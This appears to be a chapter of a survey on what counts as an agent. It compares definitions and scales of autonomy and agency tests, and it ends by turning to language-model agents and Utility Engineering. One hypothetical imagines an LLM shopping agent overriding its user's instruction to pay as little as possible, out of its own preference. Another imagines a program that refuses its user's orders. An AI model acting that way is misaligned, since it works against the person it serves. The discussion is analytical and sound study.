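Both versions are autonomous by Wooldridge and Jennings's definition, because the program controls its own purchases without Dana intervening. By Russell and Norvig's, only the second is autonomous, and only to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned. Neither is autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's definition. The second version sets itself the goal of waiting a week, but it derives that goal from Dana's list, not from a motivation of its own.

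Castelfranchi's answer depends on who the other party is. Both versions have executive autonomy from Dana, who lets them choose the shop and timing, but no motivational autonomy, since they accept any list she writes. They do have motivational autonomy from the shops. A shop wants to sell the program a $55 kettle, but the program won't adopt that goal while another shop charges $45. The shop can change what the program buys by cutting its price, but this won't change what the program believes about the kettle's quality because, as Castelfranchi points out, promises and threats don't alter beliefs.

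We need a program with motivations to separate the last two definitions. Suppose a third version is motivated to keep Dana's pantry full, and the strength of this motivation rises by 1 each day after a delivery. When the strength reaches 5, the program sets itself the goal of buying coffee, which was never on the list. But it drops this goal whenever Dana gives it an order. It meets Luck and d'Inverno's definition because it generates goals from its motivations, but it has no control over which of Dana's goals it takes on. A fourth version accepts an order only if this helps to fill the pantry, for example because a larger basket qualifies for free delivery.

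| Shopping program | Wooldridge and Jennings | Russell and Norvig | Luck and d'Inverno | Castelfranchi (autonomy from Dana) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the designer's rule | Yes | No | No | In means only |
| Learns when prices fall | Yes | As far as it has learned | No | In means only |
| Also sets pantry goals, but obeys every order | Yes | As far as it has learned | Yes | In means only, once she gives an order |
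| Also refuses orders that don't serve its goals | Yes | As far as it has learned | Yes | Yes |

Most customers would want the second version. The fourth is the most autonomous of the four, and Dana would probably uninstall it.

### Free in means but not in ends

Most engineered agents resemble the first two versions, in that somebody delegates an objective to them and they choose how to achieve it. If autonomy requires choosing one's own ends, then hardly any of the systems that much of the field studies as "autonomous agents" are autonomous.

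Some definitions avoid this by accepting delegated objectives. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes Wooldridge's 1999 definition, in which agents act autonomously "in order to meet their design objectives". According to Huber, in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, Covrigaru and Lindsay went further in 1991 and said explicitly that it doesn't matter whether a system's goals came from inside or outside it. They called a system autonomous if it has several top-level goals, has to keep some of them satisfied over time, and is free to choose between them.

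A good argument for their position is that every agent's goals come from outside if we go back far enough. Castelfranchi lists both evolution and design among the sources of goals. The pantry program's motivation came from its designer, just as the wish list came from Dana. People don't choose to feel hunger either, so if an outside origin ruled out autonomy, people wouldn't be autonomous.

Huber finds this unacceptable because an agent would still count as autonomous even if an outside force completely dominated its goals. He makes the same complaint about Luck and d'Inverno, who imply that motivations arise inside the agent but don't require it. Luck and colleagues appeal to the Greek roots of "autonomy", which mean "self" and "law". They also point out that an agent with motivations can refuse a request. If Michael asks Steve to help him write a paper, Steve can say no, and Michael has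 to persuade him. A system without motivations takes on whatever goal its user gives it, so Dana's program would work through a list even if someone who had stolen her phone typed it in.

Both sides have a point, but about different things. The argument from origins shows that where a goal came from can't settle whether an agent is autonomous. It leaves open the worry about the stolen phone, which is about who can change the program's goals now. Even if Steve's tastes come entirely from his genes and upbringing, Michael can't rewrite them by sending a message.

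Castelfranchi's relational view is therefore the most useful one here. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) describes an agent as autonomous from a particular party, for a particular goal and resource, and as dependent otherwise. Dana's program depends on her for its goals but is independent of the shops.

That is enough autonomy for most uses of game theory. A rival program bidding for the last backpack has to treat Dana's program as a player with a ranking of its own, because the rival can influence Dana's program only by changing its options or its information. The payoff matrix would be the same if Dana's program had invented the ranking itself. But the matrix would be a misleading description of a game between Dana and her program, because she can replace the program's payoffs whenever she likes.

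Depending on others doesn't always reduce autonomy in the stronger sense. Luck and colleagues note that an autonomous agent may choose to hand decisions to someone else, as we do when we follow an expert's advice. They also doubt that engineers should always want the stronger kind, since a tank or missile system that generated its own goals would be very dangerous.

### Autonomy, self-interest and supervision

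People often use "autonomous", "self-interested" and "unsupervised" as if any one of them implied the others. Each can occur alone:

- Autonomy: a small robot roams a laboratory and learns from its bumps to turn earlier near table legs. It acts by itself and learns from experience, but it works by reflexes and doesn't rank outcomes. A technician watches it with a hand on the stop button.
- Self-interest in the technical sense: a chess program picks the move it ranks highest, using a formula that its designer wrote and that never changes. A person checks every move and can replace it.
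- Lack of supervision: a garden sprinkler runs on a timer while its owners are on holiday. Nobody intervenes, but it doesn't learn, rank outcomes or control anything about its own schedule.

Autonomy doesn't imply selfishness either. The third shopping program generates its own goals, but all of them are about Dana's pantry. Wooldridge and Jennings list benevolence separately from autonomy, as a further property that some researchers assume agents have.

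These distinctions matter when researchers try to measure autonomy, because most current scales measure something close to how far a system runs without people, a property the sprinkler also has.

### Putting autonomy on a scale

Researchers first tried to measure autonomy by looking at an agent's internal workings or its share of the decisions. Luck and colleagues describe a proposal by Barber and Martin in which an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that decides jointly has less as more parties join in, and one that only follows commands has none. Huber instead counted the steps of reasoning and representation on the shortest route from an outside influence to the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and abilities. A score of zero means that outsiders can write directly into the agent, while an infinite score, which Huber calls "completely sociopathic", means that nothing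 can influence it.

Huber's count usefully distinguishes a gullible agent from one that checks what it hears, but it seems a poor guide to how well the checks work. An agent with three filters that let everything through would score higher than an agent with one strict filter.

Later scales mostly describe how people and machines share the work. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), they go back to ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. That framework itself uses a newer scale, from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. Applied to Dana's program, the levels would look like this:

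| Level | User's role | What the program does | What Dana does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Compares prices when she asks | Plans and makes every purchase |
| L2 | Collaborator | Searches for the lamp while she looks for a kettle | Edits the plan and takes over when she likes |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans the shopping and asks which style of lamp she prefers | Gives feedback, but can't take over directly |
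| L4 | Approver | Chooses everything and asks only before it pays | Approves or rejects |
| L5 | Observer | Chooses and pays | Reads the log and can switch the program off |

Feng and colleagues' main point is that developers choose how autonomous to make an agent, and that a more capable agent needn't be more autonomous. The model, tools and wish list can be the same at every level. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only use a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

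Higher levels aren't always better. L4 saves the user many small decisions, but bored users may approve everything without looking. Feng and colleagues see a case for L5 mainly where human involvement would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and its mistakes can't affect anything outside it.

The proposed way to measure an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person gives it the kind of help typical of L4, then of L3, and so on until it reaches that rate. If the required rate is 80%, an agent that manages 60% alone, 72% with approvals (L4) and 85% with consultation (L3) would be at L3.

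This test doesn't quite fit the definition. If the developers only replaced the agent's model with a better one, the agent might reach 80% without help and move up to L5, even though the user's role in the design hadn't changed. The test measures how much help an agent needs to do well, which depends on its ability as well as its design. Similarly, a weak agent that never asks for help is at L5 by design, but its results would put it at a lower level.

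### Autonomy as one dimension among several

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy on a scale from A.0 to A.5, adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. A system at A.0 can act only as dictated by its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. At A.2, it can do a range of tasks while its principal stays ready to take control. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but relies on its principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it performs all tasks without oversight.

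Autonomy is only one of their four dimensions. Efficacy is how much the system can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity covers planning, subgoals and trade-offs, and generality is the range of tasks. They rated four systems, most of them now old:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
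| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Autonomy alone is a poor measure of risk. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to a computer, but the two clearly raise different concerns. One reason, shown in the efficacy column, is that AlphaGo can affect only a game board.

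Luck and d'Inverno use "autonomy" to mean the ability to generate one's own goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave that ability off their autonomy scale and place it at the top level of goal complexity, where a system can create its own goal structures without limit. A system could therefore reach A.5 on their autonomy scale while pursuing only delegated objectives.

### How current products score

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, rated 30 widely used products on the five user-role levels, as the products stood at the end of 2025. They worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and didn't run experiments. Most products cover a range of levels:

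| Type of product | Number | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1–L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | L1–L2 while someone sets them up, L3–L5 once they are running |

A chat assistant usually does one round of work and waits for the next message, so its autonomy level is low. But the same product may offer ordinary chat at L1 and a "deep research" mode at L3–L5. Staufer and colleagues put ChatGPT Agent at L2–L4, partly because it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. They put Perplexity's Comet browser at L4–L5, the highest in the index, because users can't easily steer it once it has started. HubSpot's business agents are at L1–L3 while a customer configures them, and at L5 when a database change triggers them to run in the background.

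A high level of autonomy doesn't always come with a clear way to stop the agent. Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that run autonomously have no documented way to stop it. The developers may have built one without describing it.

Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition. If an employer assigns a business agent to answer customers' emails, an L5 rating doesn't indicate that the agent has any goals beyond that job.

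### Whether the scales agree

The scales agree on the general direction, since all of them put a system higher when people do less. They agree much less on where one level ends and the next begins. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, set out four of them together, including one by Morris and colleagues that is based on the AI's role and one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Suppose Dana's program chooses everything by itself but needs her approval before it pays. Going by the published descriptions, it would score roughly as follows:

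| Scale | What it is based on | Level of Dana's program |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L4, second highest of five |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 4 ("expert"), second highest of five |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tasks done without oversight | A.3, in the upper middle of a scale from 0 to 5 |
| OECD | Who decides on an action | "Low-action autonomy", second lowest of four |

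The OECD's rating is low because the program can't complete a purchase until Dana agrees, while Feng and colleagues' rating is high because she has so little to do before then. Scales can also use the same words differently. "Collaborator" is level 2 for Feng and colleagues but level 3 for Morris and colleagues, and the "consultant" is the user on Feng's scale but the AI on Morris's.

Conversions between the scales are unreliable for the same reason. Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as equivalent to L2, but Dana's program fits the descriptions of both A.3 and L4. AlphaGo is even harder to place. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems, but nobody has any say in its moves during a game, which is closer to L5.

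One problem with rating autonomy by a single number is that the number has to cover several kinds of authority. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start it, and to change how people and AI work together. It also lets a system have different levels in different tasks. For example, Dana might let the program buy coffee at any time but insist on approving any purchase over $50, which no single level would describe.

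## Tests for what counts as an agent, and why none is standard

A scale of autonomy is useful only after someone has decided which systems are agents, and researchers have never agreed on how to decide. In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked at a workshop that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings, who reported the remark, knew of no definition that everyone accepted. More than ten years later, Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook still did not define the term precisely.

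Many tests for agency have been proposed, and the usual hard case for them is a thermostat. It senses its surroundings and chooses between two actions, so it meets the basic definition of an agent, but most people would hesitate to put it in the same category as a person or a chess program.

### Lists of properties

The simplest kind of test is a checklist, and Wooldridge and Jennings offer two. Their "weak" notion of an agent requires four properties: autonomy (acting without direct intervention), social ability (exchanging messages with other agents or people), reactivity (noticing changes around it and responding in time), and pro-activeness (taking the initiative in pursuit of goals). Their "strong" notion adds that designers describe or build the system with concepts that usually apply to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers also include emotions.

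In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) tried to separate agents from ordinary software. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. A payroll program reads data and issues payments, but its payments don't normally change the data it reads next, so it isn't an agent.

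These lists classify some ordinary machines differently. A robot vacuum cleaner that communicates with nobody fails the weak notion because it lacks social ability, but it can meet Franklin and Graesser's definition. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) also objects that most such definitions rely on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal" without defining them. Deciding whether the vacuum cleaner has "its own agenda" requires first settling much of the question of what counts as an agent.

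### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett avoids the checklist by asking how an observer can best predict what a system will do. In the physical stance, the observer works from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. In the design stance, the observer works from what the system's parts are for. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

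The intentional stance, however, can be made to fit almost anything. Wooldridge and Jennings quote Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one could describe as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is consistent and fits everything the switch does, but it adds nothing because we already have a simpler mechanical explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore count a system as an agent only if its simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

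This makes the answer depend on what the observer knows. The more we understand about how a system works, the less we need to talk about its beliefs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, noted that ascribing mental qualities to machines is easiest when we know their structure, as with thermostats, but most useful when we don't fully know it. But even full knowledge may not help in practice. Someone with a complete technical description of a computer would still not use it to explain why a menu appears after a mouse click.

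Dennett also grades intentional systems. A first-order system has beliefs and desires about the world, and a second-order system also has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, as Iris had about Jack's in the tiger game. These grades rank agents by sophistication but don't set a minimum for counting as one.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of explanation. A "device" explanation is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks one of the best actions for reaching it. Let *D* be the probability of the observed behaviour under the device explanations, averaged over all the rules considered, and let *G* be its probability under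 the agent explanations, averaged over all the goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could depend only on what was in front of the triangle and on its last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion fixed rules. There were only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report:

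| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there.

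Another run shows how much the result depends on the observer's assumptions. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. If the observer considers only agents with a single fixed goal, the device explanation is better by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally change their goal, the agent explanation became better by about 700 trillion to one for the same moves. They accept this consequence and describe their result as a subjective probability that includes the observer's background knowledge.

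A very broad set of device rules causes a different problem. If the rules can be any computer program, one of them can contain a planner and a goal, and will then behave exactly like an agent. The agent explanation is still shorter, but only by the length of the planner, and watching for longer does not increase the difference. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, which would reduce the weight of device programs that contain a planner.

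### The causal test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that you can't tell from a record of behaviour whether a good result was an accident. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, and so be "optimal" for reducing the flow of water. They also note that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, attributing a goal to it can't shorten the description of its behaviour by much. Their own test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

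Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so right is the better choice. The experimenter now changes the world and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change:

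| Change | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | What an adaptive mouse does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Goes right |
| The cheese is usually on the left (90%) | 30% | Goes left |
| The ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way (75%) | 30% | Goes left |

A mouse that switches sides in the last two rows is adapting to the effects of its actions. To check that it adapts for the sake of those effects, the experimenter stops its choice from affecting where it ends up. A real decision-maker would then have no reason to respond to the cheese or the ice.

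A further experiment separates ends from means by making the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it stands. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these correctly identify who is deciding what, and for what purpose, if certain assumptions hold. The most demanding are that every agent always makes the best choice for its goals, and that the experimenter can change each relevant part of the world in a way the agents can learn about.

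The proof also assumes that separate agents have separate goals, which rules out many common-payoff games. When a person and a robot share a utility function, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. It would presumably do the same with one firm's two radio machines, although neither can see what the other sees. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake to fix in later work.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more basic objection. The test requires the modeller to separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse is, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. But the modeller can draw essentially the same causal model with or without the mechanism variables, and the test finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper avoids the distinction and replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure of how well a goal predicts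 the system's behaviour.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the causal test to define "functional agency", which has three parts: the system generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. Each part comes in degrees. For example, a self-driving car has a model of how steering affects its position, while a person can also imagine what would have happened if they had steered differently.

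### Boundaries and norms of one's own

In all of these tests, an observer decides where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Barandiaran and colleagues think a genuine agent has to do this itself. They set three conditions. The system must define its own identity as something separate from its environment (individuality). It must be an active source of what happens between the two (interactional asymmetry). And it must regulate its activity by norms of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet (normativity). Their examples show how a system can fall short in different ways:

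| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis, when this benefits the cell | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row concerns the tremor only. The same person is an agent when reaching for a cup.

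Asymmetry was the hardest condition to define. Barandiaran and colleagues decided that an agent is a system that changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff. They concede that the modeller often has to choose what counts as a "condition". They also considered asking whether the system or its environment supplies the energy, but a gliding bird supplies very little and is still acting. Another option was to measure statistically which of the two influences the other, but somebody diving off a cliff and somebody falling off it move in almost the same way after the first split second.

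Their full definition comes from the study of living cells. A cell consists of chemical processes that keep one another going and produce the membrane around them. This gives it a boundary that nobody else drew and a norm, because some conditions let it continue and others destroy it. They define an agent as a self-sustaining organization that regulates its exchanges with the environment in ways that help sustain it. It needn't be alive, since habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain themselves similarly. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still defends this approach and argues that self-maintaining systems have a distinct kind of causation in which goals take the place of equilibria.

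One of their arguments that an agent defines its own boundary is that the alternative leads to an infinite regress. If a system is an individual only because an observer marks it off, that observer needs another observer, and so on. This shows that some individuals must exist without an observer, but not that all agents must. A person who needs no observer could still draw the boundary around a machine.

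Under their definition, a system that merely optimizes a function fixed from outside isn't a model of agency. That requirement also excludes most of the programs that multi-agent researchers build.

### Eight verdicts on a thermostat

Take a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Some of the works above give a verdict on it directly, and for the others the verdict follows from the definition:

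| Test | Is the thermostat an agent? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Weak notion | No | It has no social ability |
| Strong notion | No | It would need every property of the weak notion as well |
| Franklin and Graesser's definition | Yes, if holding a set temperature is an agenda | Its heating changes the temperature it senses next |
| Intentional stance | Borderline | A mechanical description is just as simple |
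| Agent or device | About even | Rule and goal take about equally long to state |
| Causal test | No by itself, yes together with its designers | Only the designers would respond to a change in the heater |
| Functional agency | No | It has no model of outcomes and can't adapt |
| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | Other people set its boundary and its target |

Dennett describes the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain why it is a borderline case: the mechanical description "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal-based description "keep the room near the set temperature". They argue this informally, without calculating a probability. Under their method, if both descriptions fit the behaviour perfectly and each loses half its weight for every extra bit of length, two descriptions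 of equal length give a 50% probability that the thermostat is an agent. Making the mechanical description two bits longer would raise this to 80%.

Knowing that a system reacts directly to its inputs doesn't settle whether it counts as an agent. For example, one of AlphaGo's neural networks can play Go well by choosing each move without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

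To apply the causal test, suppose somebody replaces the heater with a cooler that runs on the same switch. When the room falls to 18 degrees, the thermostat turns the cooler on and leaves it running as the room gets colder. It doesn't change its rule, so it isn't an agent. The thermostat and its designers together do pass, because the designers would have written a different rule if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that for most programs that learn by reinforcement, the training process is an agent but the finished policy isn't, because it no longer adapts after training.

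The tests differ in how they treat a thermostat that follows the same rule but also checks whether the room gets warmer when the heating is on, and reverses its rule if the room gets colder. In a house with a normal heater, it behaves exactly like the old one, so an observer who compares agent and device explanations would give both the same probability of being an agent. The causal test would distinguish them as soon as somebody installed the cooler. Barandiaran and colleagues would still reject both, because a person chose the temperature and nothing happens to either thermostat if the room is cold.

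The tests give different results partly because they use different evidence. Some rely on what a system has done, some on what it would do if the world changed, and some on how it came to have its goals. Observing a thermostat for longer therefore wouldn't make the results match.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test could avoid this kind of disagreement. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and expand Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions into four by treating adaptation separately. Their claim is that nobody can check any of the four without making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. A "reference frame" is a set of such choices:

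1. *Boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a program that processes images with a neural network, the boundary could go around the whole network or only its last few layers. This can change which policy is optimal for the agent.
2. *Source of action.* When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall's fall seems to start with the ball, and when a bird flaps its wings, the movement seems to start with the bird. But causal tests give an answer only after somebody has chosen which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own test. If a model leaves out a decision but includes its immediate effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions.
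3. *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees could have the goal of setting 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A goal under which all outcomes are equally good is consistent with any behaviour at all. To exclude such cases, the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
4. *Adaptation.* A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts to what it senses. It also gives the same output every time the same input returns, so it never changes. Whether it is adaptive depends on which changes the observer counts.

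Since agency requires all four, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame too. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

A proof that agency depends on the frame would have to show more than that each condition for agency does. A system could fail to adapt in every frame where it has a meaningful goal, and lack a meaningful goal in every frame where it adapts. Both conditions would then depend on the frame, but the system would not be an agent in any frame. To rule out such cases, a proof would have to show that the four choices can vary freely enough. Agency does depend on the frame for at least one system, because the thermostat fails the causal test when the boundary is drawn around the device and passes when the boundary includes its designers.

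The four steps also differ in strength. One could reply to the step about boundaries that a thermostat and a thermostat with its designers are different things, so it isn't surprising that they have different properties. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone. The step about goals is stronger, but it mostly shows that watching a system isn't enough to identify its goal. Experiments can exclude some goals. If the broken thermostat still sets 20 degrees after somebody installs the cooler, it is much harder to believe it is trying to keep the room warm.

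If agency depends on a frame, it may still be as objective as velocity. A passenger walking forward on a train travelling at 100 km/h might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Once we choose a frame, the passenger's velocity is fixed, and we can convert it to the other frame by adding or subtracting the train's speed. Observers in both frames also agree on how soon the passenger will reach the dining car.

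Agency resembles velocity in the first of these respects. Two people who agree on the boundary, the variables and the change to the heater will get the same result from the thermostat, whatever they believed beforehand. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar position. It defines an agent relative to choices such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, but denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect". It compares systems only when these choices match.

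The comparison with velocity is weaker here, because Abel and colleagues offer no rule for converting a verdict from one frame to another. If a thermostat fails the test by itself, we have to run or imagine a new experiment to find out whether it would pass together with its designers.

Frames for agency also don't seem equally good, whereas any steadily moving train is as good a frame for velocity as another. Saying that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody it is a rock predicts nothing that physics doesn't. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power, though they leave the question open. If such a principle works, their word "arbitrary" is too strong for the choice. It seems right to call the verdict "relative", as long as people state which frame it is relative to.

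Some researchers would prefer an account that depends less on the observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that under existing approaches, whether a system counts as an agent may vary with the level of agency an observer assumes, and tries to explain instead how a system starts its own actions. Barandiaran and colleagues look for a boundary and norms in the system's own organization. Their approach is the most direct alternative to frame-dependence, and it is quite convincing for a living cell, whose membrane exists whether or not anyone observes it. But their account of action still involves the modeller's choices.

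### Whether the field needs a definition

Wooldridge and Jennings argued that the lack of a definition needn't be a problem, because if many people are building useful systems, it hardly matters whether they agree on terminology. The history of the field supports this view. For example, researchers found out why the learners in the climbing game missed the best outcome without having to settle whether those learners were agents.

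They also warned that without some discussion "agent" could become a "noise" term, a word used so loosely that readers learn nothing from it. That risk is greater now that the word appears in contracts, advertisements and proposed regulations, where it has meanings from several professions at once.

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) stresses that the agent must consent, which software doesn't do, and must act only for the principal's benefit. The game theorist's agent is nearly the reverse, since it acts on its own ranking of outcomes. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), computer scientists see agents as tools that extend our abilities, while a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. Economists use a third, looser sense and routinely treat a company's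 directors as agents of its shareholders. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that the Restatement of Agency, a standard summary of American law, says this relationship lacks the defining features of true agency. Readers told that an "AI agent" acts "for" a customer could therefore reach quite different conclusions about who is responsible for its mistakes, depending on which sense they assume.

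Definitions within the AI industry and AI research have also diverged. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) compares several. Researchers at OpenAI define "agenticness" as a matter of degree, which rises with a system's adaptability, its independence from supervision, and the complexity of its goals and environment. The chip maker NVIDIA, which profits from the technology, says that agentic AI perceives, reasons, acts and learns. Benthall and Clark, who both work at Monitaur, propose a "realist" definition in which agentic AI is a way of delivering software that carries out several connected steps within a business. Their definition would exclude a robot that explored the deep sea by itself and collected unknown creatures.

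Two other definitions use different tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow by whether it repeatedly gathers context, acts and observes the outcome. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) is deliberately stricter. An ordinary process has a program, while an agent has a "policy generator", meaning that it works out how to pursue its goals and adjusts its approach in response to feedback.

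Suppose an insurer has a program that handles claims by calling a language model five times, always in the same order. Going by the wording of each definition, it compares with the thermostat and the deep-sea robot as follows:

| Definition | Thermostat | Deep-sea robot | Claims program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated loop of context, action and outcome | Yes, read literally | Yes | No |
| Policy generator | No | Yes | No |
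| Degree of agenticness | Very low | High | Low |
| Multi-step service within a business | No | No | Yes |
| Legal agent | No | No | No |

A survey finding that half of all insurers use AI agents would mean little unless readers knew which row it had used. A law requiring companies to register their AI agents could cover the claims program but not the robot, or the other way round. Two safety studies could report different failure rates for "agents" just because one included fixed workflows.

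These definitions also share the fault that Barandiaran and colleagues found in older ones. Miehling and colleagues observe that recent definitions do not clarify the basic terms and mainly add that an agent can break a complex task into parts and carry it out with little supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid one source of dispute by not requiring an AI agent to have mental states like a person's. Their account is therefore easier to apply than the strong notion, but it leaves open how much goal-directed behaviour is enough for agency.

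A single standard definition would probably not help much, because people ask whether something is an agent for different reasons. A safety researcher who worries that a system will find new ways to reach its goal when circumstances change has good reason to use the causal test. A biologist studying the origins of life may care more about self-maintenance, and a court needs to know who authorized what. Naming the property that matters would be more useful to each of them. For example, a rule could cover "software that can spend a customer's money without asking", and it would apply to the same programs whether or not anybody called them agents.

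## How well the ideas fit language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses actions and uses tools to pursue a task. The model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of human writing, and its developer then trains it to follow instructions and be helpful. Nobody writes a utility function into it, so a game theorist who wants to represent the agent's choices in a payoff matrix first has to find out whose ranking of outcomes to use.

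Suppose Dana tells her shopping program, which runs on a language model, to haggle for a lamp and pay as little as possible. The seller would take $35, but the program agrees to $40 because that seems fair to both sides. It may have a habit, left over from training, of meeting people halfway. Or it may have its own preference about how sellers fare, in which case it would give up some of Dana's savings for them in any setting and at a consistent rate.

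These possibilities lead to different predictions. If the behaviour comes from the instruction, it should change when Dana changes the instruction. A trained habit may differ between models from different developers, and may disappear in unfamiliar situations. A stable preference should show up in many kinds of choice, and those choices should fit a single ranking.

### Asking models what they prefer

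In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a ranking in 23 models. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which event it would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

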